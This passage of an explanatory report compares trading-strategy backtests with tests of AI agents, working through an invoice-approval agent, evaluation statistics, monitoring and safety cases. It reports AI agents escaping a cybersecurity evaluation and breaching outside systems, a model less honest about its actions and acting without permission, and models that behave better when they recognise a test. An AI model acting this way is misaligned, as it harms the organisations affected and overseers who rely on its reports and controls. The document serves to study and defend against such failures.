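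This study seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found many tests that reject correct work. METR had maintainers review a few fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and they would have accepted a fix for only one task. Both findings can be right, because a fix that an unfair test rejected may still be bad, and because OpenAI looked only at tasks that a model often failed. For someone who needs code that a project would accept, correcting the tests may therefore raise scores less than one would expect from OpenAI's figures.

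### Open-ended research

Automatic tests work only for tasks with a checkable answer, which open-ended research lacks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead had people grade the work. They gave each of the main questions from two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

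The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed hypotheses much like the original authors' but tested them on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as findings. AI reviewers criticised the drafts dozens of times, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their credit unspent.

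Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and got a similar result, which makes poor agent software a less likely explanation. However, GPT-6 Astra is newer than either of the models they tested.

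In other evaluations, agents have beaten human experts at tasks with a fixed numerical target, such as training a small language model faster. Those scores may be accurate but still be poor evidence of whether an agent can choose a good question to investigate or recognise that an approach has failed. Correcting for the number of trials would not fix this, because the test did not measure those skills.

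Blind peer review could test such skills, but it again allows selective reporting. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can easily submit many AI-written papers and mention only those that reviewers accept. If each paper had an independent 20% chance of acceptance, the chance of at least one acceptance in ten submissions would be 89%.

### From more code to more software

A buyer may care more about what the whole organisation produces than about whether each task succeeds. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted AI tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone. They compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier. With all the tools together, the number of saved code changes rose by 180%, projects by 50% and software releases by 30%. In four large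 app stores, new apps became more common, but their total use in their first three months did not rise.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one can hardly replace the other. If the two count equally in production, the relationship is:

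output = (0.5 × AI output⁻³ + 0.5 × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

AI output and human effort both start at 1. Tripling AI output while human effort stays the same raises total output by about 24%, and unlimited AI output raises it by only 26%. The full model has several such stages, so this example only illustrates why the gains fade.

This gap is not overfitting either, since the agents may have done each task as well as their tests predicted. A company can also narrow it without changing the agent, by speeding up its reviews. But Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads, so some of the extra code may have been poor. They also did not cover software that companies write for their own use.

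These studies of agents at work show that a test score can far exceed the useful result, but they do not give a percentage by which to discount another agent's score. None of them resembles Quantopian's comparison of 888 algorithms, which matched each backtest with the same algorithm's later results.

### Models that recognise a test

A fixed trading rule acts the same way in a backtest as in the market if it receives the same prices, but an AI model may notice signs that it is in a test, such as an artificial file or an unusually neat problem, and behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It can distort a score in either direction, because a model that recognises a test could behave more carefully, or could search for the grading program instead of doing the work.

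Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests out of ten. In 1,000 test tasks it will take about two shortcuts, a rate of 0.2%, which is a tenth of the true rate. Running 10,000 tasks would give the same 0.2% with a smaller margin of error. New tasks would not help if they also looked like tests.

Evaluation awareness is therefore a different problem from overfitting. More data reduces selection luck and an untouched holdout reveals it, but both may leave the error from evaluation awareness unchanged.

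The evidence from GPT-5.6 Sol is limited. METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment", but did not report how often this changed the model's behaviour or whether the model would have behaved worse outside the test. Sol's misbehaviour was also fairly open, which METR found somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch more serious problems too.

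A better result from a future model could be harder to interpret, because a model that cheats much less may have been fixed or may have learned to avoid detection. METR credits OpenAI with not training the model on its written reasoning in ways that would teach it to hide its intentions, since that reasoning is one place where a difference between test and real behaviour might show. METR concludes that outsiders cannot settle the question with a traditional test before release, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

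## Testing an AI agent before giving it authority

Suppose a company pays 10,000 supplier invoices a year, about 40 each working day, and wants an AI agent to approve them. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, then approves it, rejects it or refers it to staff. Most mistakes are easy to correct. If the agent rejects a valid invoice, the supplier complains and staff fix the error. A serious failure is approving a payment that the company doesn't owe or that goes to the wrong bank account.

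Tipalti, a payments-software company, already sells an agent like this, which handles invoices from arrival to payment. PYMNTS's *FinTechs Hand AI Agents the Company Card* describes company cards that let agents buy supplies and pay vendors within spending limits. It also reports that 52% of finance chiefs would let an AI system recommend changes to cash reserves or payment timing, but fewer than a third would let one move money between budgets.

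### Setting the authority and the worst loss

An investor decides how much money to risk on a strategy before trading starts. Someone who buys shares without borrowing can lose no more than that amount. The company can set a similar limit by capping the agent at $5,000 per payment and $50,000 per day.

The worst loss also depends on how soon someone notices a problem. It is $250,000 if staff check the agent's approvals every five working days, but about $1 million if errors show up only in the suppliers' monthly statements.

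The caps work only if the agent can't get around them. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that giving one agent access to email, purchasing, accounting and payment systems can put a company's separate financial controls under a single identity. An agent that could add a supplier, enter an order and approve the invoice could pay a business that does not exist, so someone else should control the list of suppliers and their bank details.

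Gencay's trading system follows the same principle by using an approved list of inputs. He considers a written instruction to avoid look-ahead a weak safeguard. The same applies to payments, where the agent should have no permission to change bank details, regardless of its instructions.

### Recording every version

Before choosing an agent, developers might try two models, five sets of instructions and two ways of reading scanned invoices, which makes 20 versions. Each version they test counts as a trial, just as each tested version of a trading strategy does. Developers should log the model, instructions, tools and results of every version, including those they abandoned after a few bad results.

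Gencay argues that any agent that searches through many solutions and reports the best one should also have its trials recorded. The deflated Sharpe ratio is specific to investment returns, but he suggests equivalents for other agents, such as judging a coding agent's score on a hidden test set against the number of fixes it had already tried on the visible tests.

He also says he has not tested this approach outside finance, though he sees nothing in it specific to finance. The reasoning is sound, but the benefit may be small, since selection luck usually adds only a few points to an AI agent's test score. Luck can matter more when the result is a count of rare failures.

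### Keeping an unseen test set

A holdout works for invoices much as it does for prices. The company sets aside 300 recent invoices, has an experienced accountant determine the correct answer for each, and runs only the chosen version of the agent on them, once. Invoices from one supplier look alike, so no supplier should appear in both the development data and the test, for the same reason that researchers purge overlapping data in cross-validation.

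Suppose the agent completes all 300 without a serious failure, and the runs are independent.

1. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs is (1 − p)³⁰⁰.
2. At a rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.
3. The company can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but it can't rule out lower ones.
4. A rate of 1% would mean about 100 serious failures in 10,000 payments.

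A convenient approximation for the limit is 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

| Clean independent runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures at that rate in 10,000 payments |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The 1% is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. One failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%. Only invoices the agent decided itself should count as runs. If it referred 240 of the 300 to staff, its clean record covers only 60 decisions, and the limit rises to 4.9%.

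If the developers instead run all 20 versions on the 300 invoices and keep one that had no failures, the calculation no longer holds. Even if every version fails 1% of the time, there is a 63% chance that at least one will process all 300 without a failure, assuming the versions fail independently. Correcting for 20 versions takes about 600 clean runs instead of 300, and correcting for 1,000 versions takes about 1,000. This is a small amount of extra testing compared with trading, where the same kind of correction can require many more years of data.

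A strict test also rejects good agents. Showing that an agent's failure rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 runs without a failure. An agent with a true failure rate of exactly 0.1% would pass this test only 5% of the time, and an agent with a rate ten times lower would still be rejected 26% of the time.

### Why representative, independent runs are hard to get

The invoices that matter most are rare. Suppose one in 2,000 is a fraud that directs payment to a criminal's account. A random sample of 300 invoices will contain no such fraud 86% of the time, so an error-free result is almost no evidence that the agent would catch one. The company can also test the agent on 300 invented frauds, but these will cover only the tricks its staff can think of. Criminals may also change their methods once they learn what the agent approves, much as traders reduce the returns from a published signal by trading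 on it.

How AI models rank on safety can depend on which situations are tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be correct because the tests cover different situations, but a company that saw only OpenAI's result would have been too confident in Astra.

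Independent runs are also hard to get. If the 300 invoices come from 30 suppliers, and the agent gets each supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong, the test contains only 30 independent runs. The limit is then 9.5% instead of 1%. Running 30 invoices ten times each has much the same problem.

Failures in use may also come in clusters. When a large supplier changes its invoice layout, the agent may misread every invoice from that supplier that day. An average failure rate of 1% could then mean months without a failure followed by dozens in one afternoon, so the agent needs a daily cap as well as a cap per payment.

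### Running the agent alongside staff

In the next step, staff continue to approve every invoice while the agent records what it would have done. As in paper trading, the advantage is that the test uses data that did not exist when the developers finalized the agent. It also tests the agent's connections to the company's real systems.

The agent must not learn from the staff's answers during the trial, and staff should make their decisions before they see the agent's. Someone else should review every disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent. That person should also review a random sample of the agreements, because the agent and the staff may have missed the same fraud.

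Six months of paper trading gives little evidence of whether a strategy makes money. A trial with invoices can be more informative, since each invoice is a separate test. At 40 invoices a day, the company would have 3,000 results after 15 weeks, enough to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% if none were failures and all were independent. But the trial can't show how suppliers and criminals will respond once the agent's decisions take effect.

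### When the test itself causes harm

Testing an AI agent can cause damage outside the firm because the agent takes actions, while a backtest only reads old prices. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation, compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened before anyone had decided to give the agents authority.

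OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them in most other settings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers.

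OpenAI then in effect backtested the new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from July. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is in-sample evidence, since OpenAI expanded the monitoring in response to that incident.

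The system faced a real test on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet. It raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Yet Mint reports that the training run stopped about two and a half hours after the alert. Under the procedure Help Net Security described in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they couldn't dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. The replay had tested the software's speed but not how quickly people would act on an alert. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

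A payment agent is far less able to cause this kind of damage, but the same precautions apply on a smaller scale. During the trial alongside staff, it should have no password or key that works on the payment system. The company should also practise switching it off and time how long that takes.

### Granting small powers that staff can reverse

In the next step, the agent approves small payments to existing suppliers, much as a trader might test a strategy with a small amount of real money. Money that has left the account can be hard to recover, so the company could hold each approved payment for two days to give staff time to cancel it.

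The size of the limit determines how much evidence the company needs. Suppose the agent saves $5 of staff time per payment and a serious failure loses the full amount of the payment. The agent breaks even if its failure rate equals the saving divided by the loss. Combined with the approximation above, this gives:

clean runs needed ≈ 3 × loss per failure ÷ saving per payment

| Limit per payment | Break-even failure rate | Clean runs needed | Time at 40 a day |
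|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1% | 300 | 8 working days |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 15 weeks |
| $50,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 3 years |

With a $500 limit, the company could have enough evidence within two weeks. At $50,000, it would have to wait about as long as an investor testing a very good strategy. These are minimums, because an agent at the break-even rate saves the company nothing overall.

Success with small payments doesn't guarantee success with large ones, just as a $100,000 trading trial can't show what a $100 million fund would earn. Large invoices tend to have more complicated terms and are more attractive to criminals. The company can raise the agent's payment limit in steps while the agent continues to process invoices above the limit without its decisions being carried out.

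Tipalti says customers can let its agent do more by itself as their confidence grows. Confidence is a poor criterion, because a few weeks without visible problems will raise it whether or not the agent is safe. The customer should write down in advance how many clean payments it requires before each increase in the agent's limit, and which events would reduce that limit.

### Retesting after the model or its tools change

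The agent's forward record starts again when its developer replaces the model, rewrites the instructions or adds a tool such as email, just as a strategy's record does when its rules change. Replacing the model needs more caution than changing a trading rule, because it can alter the agent's behaviour in ways nobody intended.

OpenAI, for example, had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. Internal tests had found the model better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing difficult tasks. However, it was less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to continue without permission or to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

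A payment agent built on such a model might approve more invoices without help, which would look like an improvement. But some of the extra approvals could be for invoices with no delivery record, where the older version would have asked a person.

The decision shows that a company will sometimes act on a bad test result, even close to a planned launch. Customers never used the model, so the case provides no evidence of how well the tests predict behaviour in use. Investors have the same problem with strategies that a bank tested but never launched.

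Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was released on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. In 75 days, the company in the example would have received about 2,100 invoices, too few for the 3,000 clean runs that a $5,000 limit requires. A company that switched to each new model at that pace would never finish its trial. It can avoid this by keeping one version for as long as the developer supports it, or by returning to a lower limit after each change.

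For each retest, the company should rerun the invoices that earlier versions got wrong and add new ones from recent weeks. The old invoices show whether past errors have returned, but developers have seen them and can tune the agent to handle them, so only the new invoices are out-of-sample.

OpenAI's leaders have proposed a rule of this kind for the industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (1 December 2026), developers would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. The levels would be set partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has published figures for its own models. The company's chief scientist accepts that such figures are hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders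 can't verify OpenAI's because they come from its internal code. An investor similarly can't verify a backtest without seeing the underlying trades.

### Where the comparison with trading fails

Tests of trading strategies mostly estimate an average return, and an investor can accept many losses if the gains are larger. But the decision to give an agent authority often depends on a single rare event. Suppose the agent could approve a $5 million payment. The formula above would require 3 million clean runs, or 300 years of the company's invoices. The formula also assumes that many small savings can make up for one huge loss, which isn't true if the loss would bankrupt the company. No practical test can justify that authority, so a person should still approve such payments.

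The losses may also exceed any limit on payments, because an agent that reads the company's email could send confidential prices to a competitor or expose its suppliers' bank details. A short seller can likewise lose more than the original stake, but that loss is measured in money and appears in the account the same day.

An agent's failures can take much longer to appear. A supplier may report a missing payment within weeks, but a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist may go unnoticed until an audit a year later. A trial that reports no serious failures may therefore have had some that nobody has found yet. If only half of all failures are found during the trial, 300 runs with no known failures rule out failure rates above about 2%, rather than 1%, so there could still be 200 failures in 10,000 payments.

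Unlike a fixed trading rule, an AI agent may recognise when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If it were careful only while staff reviewed its decisions, a longer trial would not reveal the problem. Once the agent has authority, random checks of past payments that were not marked in advance offer some protection. For training, OpenAI has suggested tracking how often models recognise that they are being tested and setting thresholds above which work must stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

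### Making a safety case

Since tests can't rule out rare disasters, the decision to give an agent authority has to rest on other evidence as well. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power collect this evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context.

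The case for the payment agent might include the claim that the company can't lose more than $250,000 before someone notices. The evidence would include the agent's permissions, the weekly check results and how long staff took to switch it off in practice. This claim would not depend on the agent behaving well, which is the part of the case that tests support least. A second claim, that the agent will save more money than it loses, would depend on the test results.

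On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for making a safety case before training its most advanced models. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted they would be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and not the model's later use by staff and customers. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by its employees, and again before release.

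IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case, and that any one of them could veto the training. This is stricter than an ordinary investment committee, but developers who know the standard can still keep adjusting the model until it passes, as researchers do with a backtest that falls short of a firm's threshold. The reviewers therefore need the log of earlier attempts and at least one test that the developers have not seen.

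In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the guidelines but doubts that following all of them would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident, even when a safeguard stops it. The payment company could adopt this rule at no cost. If the agent tries to approve an $8,000 invoice and the $5,000 cap blocks it, the company loses no money but should still treat the attempt as a serious failure when deciding whether to raise the cap.
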